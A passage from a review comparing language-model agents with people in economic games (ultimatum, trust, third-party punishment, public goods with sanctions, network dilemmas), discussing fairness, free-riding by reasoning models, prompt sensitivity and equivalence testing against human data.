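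The comparison with people is also doubtful. Corazzini and colleagues describe Gemma's estimated aversion to being behind, 0.454, as substantially lower than human estimates, which they put at 0.6 to 1. But it is almost the same as the average of 0.467 in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis. Taken at face value, the estimate would make Gemma about as averse to being behind as people are, even though it hardly ever refused an offer.

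The estimate of beta comes from the average offer, which was close to half. An offer that high can reflect fear of refusal as well as concern for the responder. With the mix of responders that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, a selfish proposer offers a third of the pot, but a beta of only 0.24 is enough to make a proposer prefer an offer of 44%, which no responder would refuse. Gemma's beta could therefore be well below 0.54. It is probably still higher than alpha, the reverse of the usual order, because alpha is so low. A dictator game would give a better estimate of beta, because the recipient can't refuse.

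### Punishing unfairness to someone else

People sometimes give up some of their own earnings to punish unfairness even when they are not its victims. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, studied this in a three-player game. A dictator divided 30 points with a receiver. An observer with 10 points could then give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero. The researchers compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 agents running on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

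People punished more often as the split became more unequal, and less often as punishment became more expensive. Overall, the agents punished more than people did. Their punishment rose sharply between an equal split and a 16:14 split, then stayed high and fairly stable up to 20:10. Cost affected the agents' decisions less than people's, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more. The two reasoning models responded to cost more like people than the other two models did.

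Wu and colleagues interpret the jump as a strict rule that every equal split is acceptable and every unequal one deserves punishment. The similarity of the agents could also explain part of it. If one person punishes from 16:14 upwards and another only from 19:11, each switches abruptly, but the average over many people with different limits rises gradually. Agents running on the same model may have nearly the same limit, so their average jumps. That would explain why the jump is steep, but not why it comes as early as 16:14, where an agent pays to destroy 16 points because the dictator kept one point more than an equal share.

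In the main experiment, people and agents rated their feelings before deciding whether to punish. When Wu and colleagues left out these ratings, both punished less, and the drop was larger in three of the four models than in people. Asking about feelings therefore caused part of the difference between models and people in the main experiment.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that inducing sadness or disgust made most models refuse more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, as it does with people. The models may have learned this from published accounts of the human experiments.

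In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 kept nearly everything as a dictator, but as an observer it readily punished dictators who kept slightly more than half. The wording may account for some of this difference, since the dictator prompt recommended the smallest possible gift and the observer prompt asked for feelings about an unfair one. Still, a single pair of alpha and beta values would not predict both behaviours well.

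### Trusting and repaying

In a single-round trust game, people and three chatbots each sent about half their points on average when they moved first. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. Both players started with 12 points. The first mover could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the second player received three times the amount sent.

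People and the chatbots differed more in what they returned. People gave back 17% of all the points they held, and the chatbots 23% to 32%. These shares look low beside the usual human figure of 37% because they also count the second mover's own 12 points. If the first mover sends 8 points, the second mover has 36. Returning 17% gives back about 6 points, so the first mover loses 2. Returning 32%, as ChatGPT-4 did, gives back 11.5, so the first mover gains 3.5. That is still well below the 16 points needed for an equal split.

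The gap between people and models widened when the same partners played six rounds. People sent and returned more than in a single round, and they rewarded each other's generosity. When a second mover returned 10 percentage points more, the human first mover sent about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely responded to higher returns, and Claude responded by sending slightly less. In a variant that could end early on the roll of a die, even the models' few human-like adjustments were inconsistent.

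Some of this may be due to how the researchers ran the repeated games. They had each chatbot play against itself and produce five six-round games per request. A model that controls both players has no need to learn whether its partner can be trusted. A fairer test would pair it with a separate player whose next move was hidden from it. The human comparison is also limited because it used 82 women from an experiment on testosterone. All the chatbot data date from November 2023 to January 2024.

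Personas had about twice as much effect as the choice of chatbot, but chatbots given selfish personas did not behave much like selfish people. People whom the researchers classed as selfish, because they gave little in a dictator game, still returned 18% in the single-round trust game, about as much as everyone else. When told to be selfish, Claude returned nothing and ChatGPT-4 returned 7%. The selfish people apparently still felt bound to repay a favour, but the instruction to be selfish largely stopped these two models from repaying.

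### Does stronger reasoning make models more selfish?

If both players in an ultimatum game are selfish, the equilibrium is for the proposer to make a tiny offer and the responder to accept it, because neither could do better by changing strategy at any stage. Models might therefore become less like people as they get better at reasoning.

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) reviewed fifteen comparisons of models with people and found that models were consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, however, fairer offers are nearer half the money and offers closer to equilibrium are nearer zero, so a summary that includes both fits almost any result. Two entries in Teo's table also have no human participants.

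Teo's claim that stronger reasoning moves models towards equilibrium is based on one of these studies. In *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-Like Decision Making*, Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, then gave GPT-4 example decisions, and finally added a reason to each example, counting each step as an increase in reasoning ability. GPT-4 without examples offered 50 out of 100 almost every time. With examples and reasons, its most common offer was usually 40, and as a responder it refused offers of 10 or less and accepted almost everything above 20.

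An offer of 40 is still far above zero, and it equals the human average. Kitadai and colleagues also took their examples from real people's decisions, so the model may have been imitating those people. Their experiment did not include what are now called reasoning models.

More recent results are mixed. In the ten-model experiment, offers rose from 2% with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 38% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 23% with OpenAI's GPT-4 to 45% with GPT-5.1, so both companies' newer models were further from equilibrium. DeepSeek-R1 offered 4%, which is close to equilibrium. According to Polachek and colleagues, it was the only one of the ten that wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the other results mainly compare newer models with older ones. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, GPT-5 mini was close to equilibrium in both roles. But Polachek and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to answer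 as a human, while Araujo and Uhlig gave GPT-5 mini no such instruction, so the difference between the two models may have little to do with reasoning.

Direct comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models give the claim more support. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 gave less than GPT-4o in the dictator game. o1 also punished unfairness less, both as a victim and as an observer, though the difference in ultimatum refusals was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found more free-riding among reasoning models in public goods games. But in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, greater attention to cost made reasoning models behave more like people.

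A model can move towards equilibrium without becoming more selfish. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a game in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does. Reasoning models, including Claude 4.6, cooperated in every round, while non-reasoning models often failed to. Reasoning may mainly help models see which choice earns them more, and in the ultimatum game that depends on whom they expect to face. A proposer who expects a typical person should offer considerably more than one who expects a player that only maximises its own payoff. To separate this strategic reasoning from generosity, researchers could run one model at several levels of reasoning effort, state how likely the responder is to refuse each offer, and then remove the right to refuse.

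## Public goods games: contributing, free-riding and punishing

A responder in an ultimatum game can punish a stingy proposer by refusing the offer, but players in an ordinary public goods game can respond to a free-rider only by contributing less, which also hurts the other contributors. If most people are conditional cooperators, these responses would produce the usual decline in contributions. Letting players punish one another is a good test of this explanation because it gives contributors another way to respond.

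### What punishment does to human contributions

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999; journal version 2000), Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play the four-player game described earlier. Each player received 20 tokens per round and a return of 0.4 for each token in the pool. They played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups stayed together, while the computer reshuffled others after every round.

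In the rounds with punishment, members saw what each of the others had contributed and could then assign them points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token and two cost 2, but the cost rose faster after that, reaching 30 tokens for ten points.

| Groups | Average contribution in the final round, without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
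| Reshuffled every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final round, among groups that stayed together, 53% of students gave nothing when punishment was not available, and 82.5% gave everything when it was.

The other members of a group can deter a free-rider by assigning only one punishment point each. When the other three contribute everything, a free-rider earns 44 tokens, compared with 32 for contributing. If all three assign a point, the free-rider loses 30% and ends with 30.8 tokens, which is less than contributing would have earned.

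A selfish member would not spend even that one token in the final round, when punishment cannot influence later behaviour. Inequality aversion could explain the punishment, but a lone punisher would have to be strongly averse. One point costs the punisher 1 token and the free-rider 4.4, but it also puts the punisher 1 token behind each of the other two contributors. The total amount by which the punisher trails the others therefore falls only from 20 tokens to 18.6. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, that reduction is worth a token only if alpha is above about 2.1, though a lower alpha is enough if others punish as well. Fehr and Gächter put more weight on anger at free-riders.

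The students mostly punished low contributors. In the stable groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and so lost about two thirds of their earnings. High contributors received far fewer points.

Six of the stable groups played the rounds without punishment first. Their contributions had fallen by round ten, but when punishment became possible in round 11, all six groups contributed more than they had in round one, before anyone had been punished. The selfish students presumably expected to be punished for free-riding, and the others could now expect them to contribute. This fits the view that conditional cooperation causes the usual decline in contributions.

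### Choosing a group that can punish

People don't necessarily want to live under such a system. In an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006, participants repeatedly chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not (Gürerk, 2007, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*). The experiment had 84 participants, in seven sets of 12 (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023, *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*).

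Most participants avoided the sanctioning group at first. The people who established cooperation there contributed a lot and punished free-riders harshly, which was expensive for everybody. But as contributions rose, the group became more profitable than the one without sanctions, and others moved in. By the end, about 93% of participants had joined it, and nearly all of them contributed everything. The threat of punishment was then enough, and members rarely had to carry it out.

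In a follow-up, Gürerk tested the two kinds of sanction separately. A group that could only punish did as well as the original group. When a group could only reward, contributions started fairly high but fell to low levels. He suggests contributors reward people who already contribute, so rewards do little to change free-riders.

### The same choice for language models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* gave this choice of group to language models. Each game had seven agents running on the same model and lasted 15 rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens to contribute or keep. The experimenters multiplied each group's pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In the sanctioning group, an agent could then spend a token to give another agent 1 token or take away 3.

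Four of the models were conventional, and the others were OpenAI reasoning models, including o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer in a round.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Choice of sanctioning group | Contributions over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | Rose |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | Rose |
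| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | Rose |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | Rose |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | Flat |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | Flat |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | Fell to zero |

The researchers compare Llama's average with a human average of 18.3. The human figure probably covers only the sanctioning group, because most people started in the other group, so the match may be less close than it looks.

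The conventional models also reached their high contributions differently from people. Gürerk's participants punished 1.66 times for every reward, while the conventional models punished at most half as often as they rewarded, and GPT-4o almost never punished. Contributions collapsed in human groups that could only reward, but these agents' contributions rose, perhaps because they had no free-riders to punish.

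The reasoning models free-rode more as a group, but they varied widely. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode and gave about 10 tokens every round. Its average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, but it also free-rode more at high effort than at medium. The high-effort result comes from a single game, as does o1-preview's. All the reasoning models came from one company, and none of the comparisons used the same model with reasoning on and off.

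### Selfishness, calculation or wording?

Better calculation alone can't make an agent free-ride. In a group of seven, a member who contributes a token loses about 0.77 tokens after the return from the pool, while the other six gain 1.37 in total. A model that calculates this correctly will still contribute if it values a token for someone else at more than about 56% of a token for itself. A free-riding agent that understands the game must either value the others' tokens at less than that or consider only its own score.

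The researchers also tested o1-mini with a different multiplier, and the result supports the same conclusion. With a multiplier of 2.5, contributing is worthwhile for an agent that values others' tokens at just 30% of its own. Yet o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. The lower figure comes from one game, so the fall may be due to chance, but there was no sign of the increase that even moderate concern for others should have produced.

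It is also unclear whether the conventional models were generous. Agents whose contributions rose cited their own payoff in 94% of their explanations for choosing a group, the same share as agents whose contributions fell. One Llama agent gave all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", and because it hoped the others would reward it. The first reason is wrong in a group of seven, where each extra token loses the contributor money. Llama may therefore have contributed partly because it miscalculated its payoff.

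The prompt set no explicit goal, but it asked agents to reason deeply about "the best strategy", and the sample record of earlier rounds included the agent's rank. Both could make the task seem like a contest. The researchers also tried a version about a community project, with an "Accountable Group" instead of the sanctioning one. They correctly conclude that the basic patterns survived, but free-riding by o1-mini fell by a third, from 69% to 46%. Llama contributed as much as before. Besides changing the story, the new prompt asked agents to consider what was best for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success".

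The evidence best fits the explanation that reasoning models treat their own payoff as the goal and work out which choice maximizes it. This would also explain why they cooperated in every round of the earlier game, where cooperating always earned more. It is still unknown whether they would adopt the same goal in a task that looked less like a game.

### Agents that punished contributors

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, June 2026) compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 96 people who had played in St. Gallen. The game had the same group size (four), endowment (20 tokens) and return on contributions (0.4) as Fehr and Gächter's. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the agents' contributions rose slightly, on average, at every model size.

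Teo explains this with *level-k theory*, which sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't consider the others and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33, and a level-2 player expects that and picks 22. Teo argues that a model retrieves a level it learned to associate with a type of game during training, then keeps to it instead of learning as the rounds go on.

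The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model almost always contributed as much as before, whereas people usually contribute less.

However, the theory fits public goods games less well than guessing games. Contributing loses a player money whatever the others do, so a selfish player at level 1 or above should always contribute nothing. The tendency to match others' contributions seems to have more to do with fairness than with reasoning depth, although Teo treats it as a measure of the latter. The largest model matched others' contributions about as much as people do. When it was told what the others would give, it raised its contribution by 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each token of theirs.

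Such agents might also fail to reproduce the human decline for a simpler reason, which is that a group of four copies of one model may have no free-rider to pull contributions down. Suppose four conditional cooperators each contribute 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average contribution in the previous round. If they all start at 10 tokens, they stay at 10. If a free-rider who contributes nothing replaces one of them, the other three drop to 8, then 7.2, and eventually to about 6.7.

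Teo's experiment also gives evidence on whether training as an assistant makes models more generous, a question the dictator games left open. The versions of Qwen with this training contributed more in the first round than the versions without it, and no other setting affected first-round contributions as much. The two versions needed different prompts, because a model without assistant training can only continue a text, but the comparison is still more direct evidence than the dictator games gave.

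The agents differed most from people in their response to punishment. Punishment raised final human contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2, while the agents' contributions fell at every model size.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
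| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

People sometimes punish high contributors too, and much more in some societies than in others. The agents that did this don't seem to have been taking revenge for being punished, which is one explanation for why human free-riders do it. Being punished in one round hardly changed an agent's likelihood of punishing in the next, and two of the three models that punished high contributors already did so in round one. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" did not reliably change contributions. Teo is cautious about interpreting whom the agents punished, because the pattern varied with the model's size and the wording.

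The 32-billion-parameter model punished the right players, but its contributions still didn't rise. Punishment raises contributions only if potential free-riders expect it or learn from it. The agents may have had no reason to expect it, since none of the contribution prompts that Teo reproduces mentions a punishment stage. If the agents in these games saw the same prompts, they lacked a warning that the human participants received, and a fairer test would include it.

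### How a group can look human when its members don't

A model can reproduce the decline in contributions without reproducing the human behavior behind it. In a human group with one free-rider and three people who each contribute the group's average from the previous round, the average contribution would fall by a quarter every round. It would fall at the same rate in a group of four identical agents that each cut their contribution by a quarter every round, whatever the others do.

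| Round | Each conditional cooperator | Free-rider | Human total | Each agent | Agents' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 48 | 12 | 48 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 27 | 6.75 | 27 |

The human and agent totals are identical. If a fourth conditional cooperator replaced the free-rider in the human group, the total would stay at 27 in round four, because everyone would give the previous average of 6.75. Replacing one agent with another of the same kind would change nothing, so the agents' total would still fall to about 20. A researcher who relied on the agents would wrongly predict that removing the free-rider does not help.

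Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found something similar in a large experiment. They used a prisoner's dilemma on a network, which poses much the same conflict as a public good. In each round, players chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or defect. For each neighbour who cooperated, a player earned 7 points by cooperating or 10 by defecting. Players earned nothing from neighbours who defected.

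Of nine open-weight models, Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the average cooperation of people who had played the same game on the same networks. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's did. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated 37% of the time and Llama 4 agents 29%. The match is only rough, and the researchers had picked Llama 4 because it was the closest.

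Agents on the grid differed from one another much less than people did. The standard deviation of their cooperation rates was 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. When the neighbours changed every round, it was 5 points for agents and 21 for people. As a baseline, the researchers simulated players who all cooperated at random, with a probability equal to the human average cooperation rate. In at least two of the four conditions, these random players reproduced the spread of human behaviour better than the language model did.

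People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so, whereas on the grid, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. Making a fifth of the players choose at random brought some results closer to the human ones, but did not correct this difference.

### Choosing where to live

The last experiment has no human comparison, but it quantifies how each choice affects both the agent and everyone else. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025), 225 agents chose where to live among nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. Residents were best off when their neighbourhood was exactly half full. Being slightly over half full was better than being under by the same amount, so an agent could often gain by moving to a neighbourhood that was already at least half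 full, at its neighbours' expense.

The researchers sorted the agents' actions by their effects on the agent and on the city. The table covers only the runs without a message board. The "altruistic" category includes moves that helped the city and left the agent no worse off.

| Model | Altruistic actions | Egoistic actions | City's final reward, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0% | 55% | 86% |
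| o1-mini | 0.3% | 15% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31% | 6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 22% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0% | 100% |

Li and colleagues call the first three models "adaptive egoists" and the others "altruistic optimizers". Both groups include reasoning models, so reasoning does not always lead to selfish choices. Qwen does not fit well with the egoists, because none of its actions were egoistic. A third of its actions harmed both Qwen and the city, which looks more like confusion.

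When agents could post and like public messages on a message board, altruistic actions rose to 23% with Qwen and 3% with o1-mini. They stayed at zero with o3-mini, so "adaptive" is a poor description of that model too.

Two of the sample decisions, despite their different labels, are consistent with almost the same concern for others. An o1-mini agent moved to gain 0.02 points, which reduced the other residents' total by 1.46. A DeepSeek-R1 agent gave up 0.02 points to raise the others' total by 1.42. The first choice implies that the agent valued another resident's point at less than 1.4% of its own, and the second implies a value of more than 1.4%. The totals in the table are better evidence that the models differ.

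The prompt also asked agents to consider both their personal reward and the city's, so the altruistic models were partly following instructions. They could also benefit quickly from their sacrifices. With 225 residents, every neighbourhood can be exactly half full, which gives everyone the highest possible reward. The DeepSeek-R1 agent that accepted a drop from 0.98 to 0.96 was receiving 1.00 one step later. A selfish agent that foresaw this might have made the same move. Adding a few more residents would rule out the perfect arrangement and leave some agents with a lasting loss of reward.

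## Checks of whole agent societies against human data

Few of the researchers who simulated groups of agents compared them with human groups doing the same task. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, a review of such work, finds that researchers often rely on whether the results look plausible. Two projects published in 2026 made more systematic comparisons and reached very different conclusions. Bin Tareaf, using a benchmark called SILICA, found that language models often begin a game as people do but almost never continue that way. Researchers at Tsinghua University, using a simulation called ProSim, found that agents' willingness to help and their reactions to unfairness were human-like.

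### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

An ordinary significance test can show that a model differs from people, but it can't show that the two agree. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result may mean that the difference is negligible or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal it. For instance, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between Llama 3.1 8B's dictator gifts and the students', but that alone doesn't rule out a difference of several dollars.

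An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides how large a difference would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Let *d* be the model's average minus the human average, *s* the standard error of that difference (a measure of its uncertainty) and ε the margin. With a large sample, the two averages count as equivalent if

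$$d - 1.645\,s > -\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad d + 1.645\,s < \varepsilon$$

In other words, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes four possible outcomes when a researcher runs both kinds of test. These invented examples use the human dictator average of 28% and a margin of 5 percentage points:

| Model's average gift | Standard error | 90% interval for the difference | Significantly different? | Equivalent? |
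|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1 | −0.6 to 2.6 | No | Yes |
| 30% | 0.9 | 0.5 to 3.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | 1 | 10.4 to 13.6 | Yes | No |
| 33% | 4 | −1.6 to 11.6 | No | No |

A researcher who ran only the significance test would accept the last model as human-like and reject the second, although the second is much closer to people.

Bin Tareaf set his margins at 5 points for ultimatum offers and dictator gifts and 10 points for public goods contributions. He posted them publicly about three hours before the first run, so he couldn't widen them later to let a model pass. But his tests treat each human average as exact. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes collecting human and model answers under the same conditions, so that the comparison accounts for the uncertainty in both.

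### Human at the start, not at the end

Bin Tareaf ran twelve open-weight models 9,115 times in all. The five main games were a public goods game, an ultimatum game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game of guessing how far ahead an opponent thinks, and a game in which agents try to settle on a shared name. Only the first three involve much conflict between a player's own gain and someone else's. The table shows the averages for these three, as percentages of the endowment in the public goods game, the amount being split in the ultimatum game, and the rounds played in the prisoner's dilemma.

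| Player | Public goods, round 1 | Public goods, round 10 | Ultimatum offer | Cooperation in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 15 | 40 | 20–50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 15 | 0 | 49 | 95 |
| Qwen3 14B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 100 | 22 | 100 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57 | 79 | 40 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | 48 | 60 | 100 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 50 | 89 | 50 | 7 |
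| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 99 | 22 | 100 |
| Phi-3 mini | 53 | 79 | 49 | 83 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 | 78 | 51 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 97 | 47 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | – | – | 20 | 73 |

Eight of the eleven models with enough data passed the equivalence test for first-round contributions, but none passed for the last round. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and three didn't change. Only Qwen3 32B contributed less at the end, and it started at 15%, the level where people finish.

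The first-round matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because half is an obvious answer to a question about how much to share. Two of the models that passed averaged exactly half in every run. People average about half because some give everything, some give nothing and others fall in between. These models therefore match the human average but probably not the distribution. A short conventional program that imitates conditional cooperators matched human behavior over time much better, with giving falling from 48% to 7% in the same game.

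Only Qwen2.5 14B matched people's ultimatum offers, and no model matched the average dictator gift. In the ultimatum game, most of the other models offered more than people do, with seven offering 47% to 51%. In the prisoner's dilemma, no model's cooperation fell within the range Bin Tareaf took from human studies.

Adding punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models Bin Tareaf could compare, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Teo's Qwen agents had also contributed less with punishment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment, and didn't change at all in the two that never punished. Bin Tareaf concludes that agents respond to being punished in the opposite way to people. That is plausible, but the correlation is across models. To show how an agent reacts, he would need to compare its contributions after rounds in which others punished it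 with its contributions after rounds in which they didn't.

### Changing the form or the content of a prompt

Bin Tareaf then repeated the games with altered prompts to test whether the results depended on incidental details. Some changes affected only how the information was presented, such as the order of the two actions, the agents' names, or whether the persona appeared as a sentence or a table. Others affected the content or the set-up, including the persona's motives, a moral framing, the size of the group and the temperature.

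Changes of content or set-up had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes of form in 8 of 71. Sensitivity to content or set-up isn't necessarily a fault. Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B, which had always cooperated, stopped cooperating entirely when given a self-interested persona, but they were following an instruction. The 99-percentage-point drop in Qwen3 8B's cooperation when it was asked to reason step by step is more worrying, because many researchers would regard that request as a technical choice.

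Changes of form mattered less often, but some of the effects were very large. Reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. Qwen3 14B's cooperation fell from 85% of rounds to about 27%, which is within the human range. If the actions had been listed in that order from the start, it would have been the only model to pass. Putting the persona in a table raised Qwen2.5 7B's public goods contributions by 21% of the endowment.

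The other 63 comparisons don't prove that form made no difference, just as a non-significant difference from people doesn't prove agreement. Most altered prompts had only ten runs per model. Bin Tareaf also didn't give people the reordered or reformatted instructions, so form might affect their answers too, although a 58-point reversal would be surprising in a human sample.

### Memory or calculation?

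A model might refuse a low ultimatum offer because it has weighed the outcomes, or because it learned from its training text that people refuse offers below about a third. To distinguish these explanations, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that a responder who refused received 40 points out of a possible 100. A responder that maximizes its points should refuse anything below 40, while one that repeats the human threshold should still accept 33 or 37.

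Only offers between 30 and 40 can distinguish the two. In the first version of the test, each of the nine models played both roles, and seven never made themselves an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with a fixed list of offers and gave every responder the list twice, once with the ordinary payoffs and once with the 40-point payment for refusing.

The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the set trained to reason, refused offers of 10 to 37 in over 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. The thresholds of five others were:

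| Model | Ordinary game | When refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 25 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 33 | 10 |
| Qwen3 32B | None | 30 |

Bin Tareaf counts only the reasoning model as having moved its threshold to the right place. Qwen2.5 7B's threshold rose to 40, and it is unclear why this falls short, unless its answers were less consistent. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen2.5 14B was the only model with a human-like average offer, but it moved its threshold in the wrong direction, so we can infer little from that average about how it would respond to new payoffs.

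Qwen3 32B accepted 33 and 37 but refused 30, which Bin Tareaf interprets as a memorised boundary. Concern for the proposer could produce the same answers, because the threshold of 40 is correct only for a self-interested player. If refusing leaves the proposer with nothing, as in the ordinary game, a responder who accepts 33 gives up 7 points and the proposer gains 67, while one who accepts 30 gives up 10 and the proposer gains 70. A responder who values the proposer's points at 12% of its own would accept 33 and refuse 30.

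Varying the payment for refusing would distinguish between these explanations. If refusing paid 60, a memorised boundary would stay near a third, while the 12% responder's threshold would rise to about 55.

Another of Bin Tareaf's tests gives clearer evidence of memory. He changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned a player more, whatever the other player did. Qwen3 32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect in the last round of an ordinary dilemma, when the partner can no longer retaliate. In this version, defecting only loses the player points, so neither self-interest nor concern for the partner can explain it. Three of ten models showed some final-round defection of this kind.

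### Small models and borrowed averages

SILICA's results apply mainly to small models, because Bin Tareaf chose ones that fit on a single consumer graphics card. The largest has 32 billion parameters. Larger models may do better. *SimBench*, which combines 20 datasets on human behaviour, reports that models' ability to simulate groups of people rises steadily with size, though it is still limited in even the best models covered. The finding about reasoning comes from one small model trained on a larger one's output.

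The human averages come from different studies, mostly of university students in rich Western countries, and the benchmark for punishment comes from a single experiment. Bin Tareaf also worked alone and found that he had copied one human figure incorrectly in two places. These problems could change the verdict on a model just outside the 5-point margin, but probably not on one that contributes 97% in the final round, where people contribute 15%.

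### ProSim's three studies

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, used larger models as well as small ones. For the first two of their three studies, they recruited 104 people to do the same tasks as 104 agents.

In the first study, participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to help in six situations, such as giving up several hours of a weekend to volunteer, taking a homeless person to a shelter or lending a cherished possession. In the second, participants judged 60 divisions of 30 dollars, in which one player gave another between 10 and 15 dollars. The judge received 10 dollars and could spend up to that amount to wipe out the first player's earnings, at a price that varied between rounds.

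| Participant | Average willingness to help | Correlation with people across the six situations | Punishment of unequal splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.23 | – | Rarer when splits were fairer or punishment cost more |
| GPT-4o | 4.13 | 0.96 | Closest to people, with GPT-3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.11 | 0.91 | Rare, whatever the split or cost |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.88 | 0.92 | Closest to people, with GPT-4o |
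| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.86 | 0.77 | Frequent, largely regardless of cost |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.76 | 0.85 | Frequent, less sensitive to split and cost |

GPT-4o's ratings are close to people's, but Zhou and colleagues didn't run an equivalence test. If both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −0.32 to 0.14. GPT-4o would pass with a margin of half a point and fail with a margin of a quarter. The correlation of 0.96 comes from only six averages, so the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.64. It also measures only whether agents and people favour the same situations. GPT-3.5 scored 0.92 while being considerably more willing to help than people were. (The paper describes all five models as above the midpoint of the scale, but DeepSeek and Llama are below 4.)

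The personas may explain much of the match. An earlier version of the paper, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reproduces some of the personas. One describes a woman with "a very high tendency to help others without expecting rewards" and gives her altruism score next to the social average. Zhou and colleagues found that this trait influenced GPT-4o's ratings more than any other, as it did people's. But GPT-4o, unlike the people, had just read a sentence about how helpful to be. The researchers also drew the agents' traits at random rather than matching them to the participants', so the study can't test whether agents behave like individual participants.

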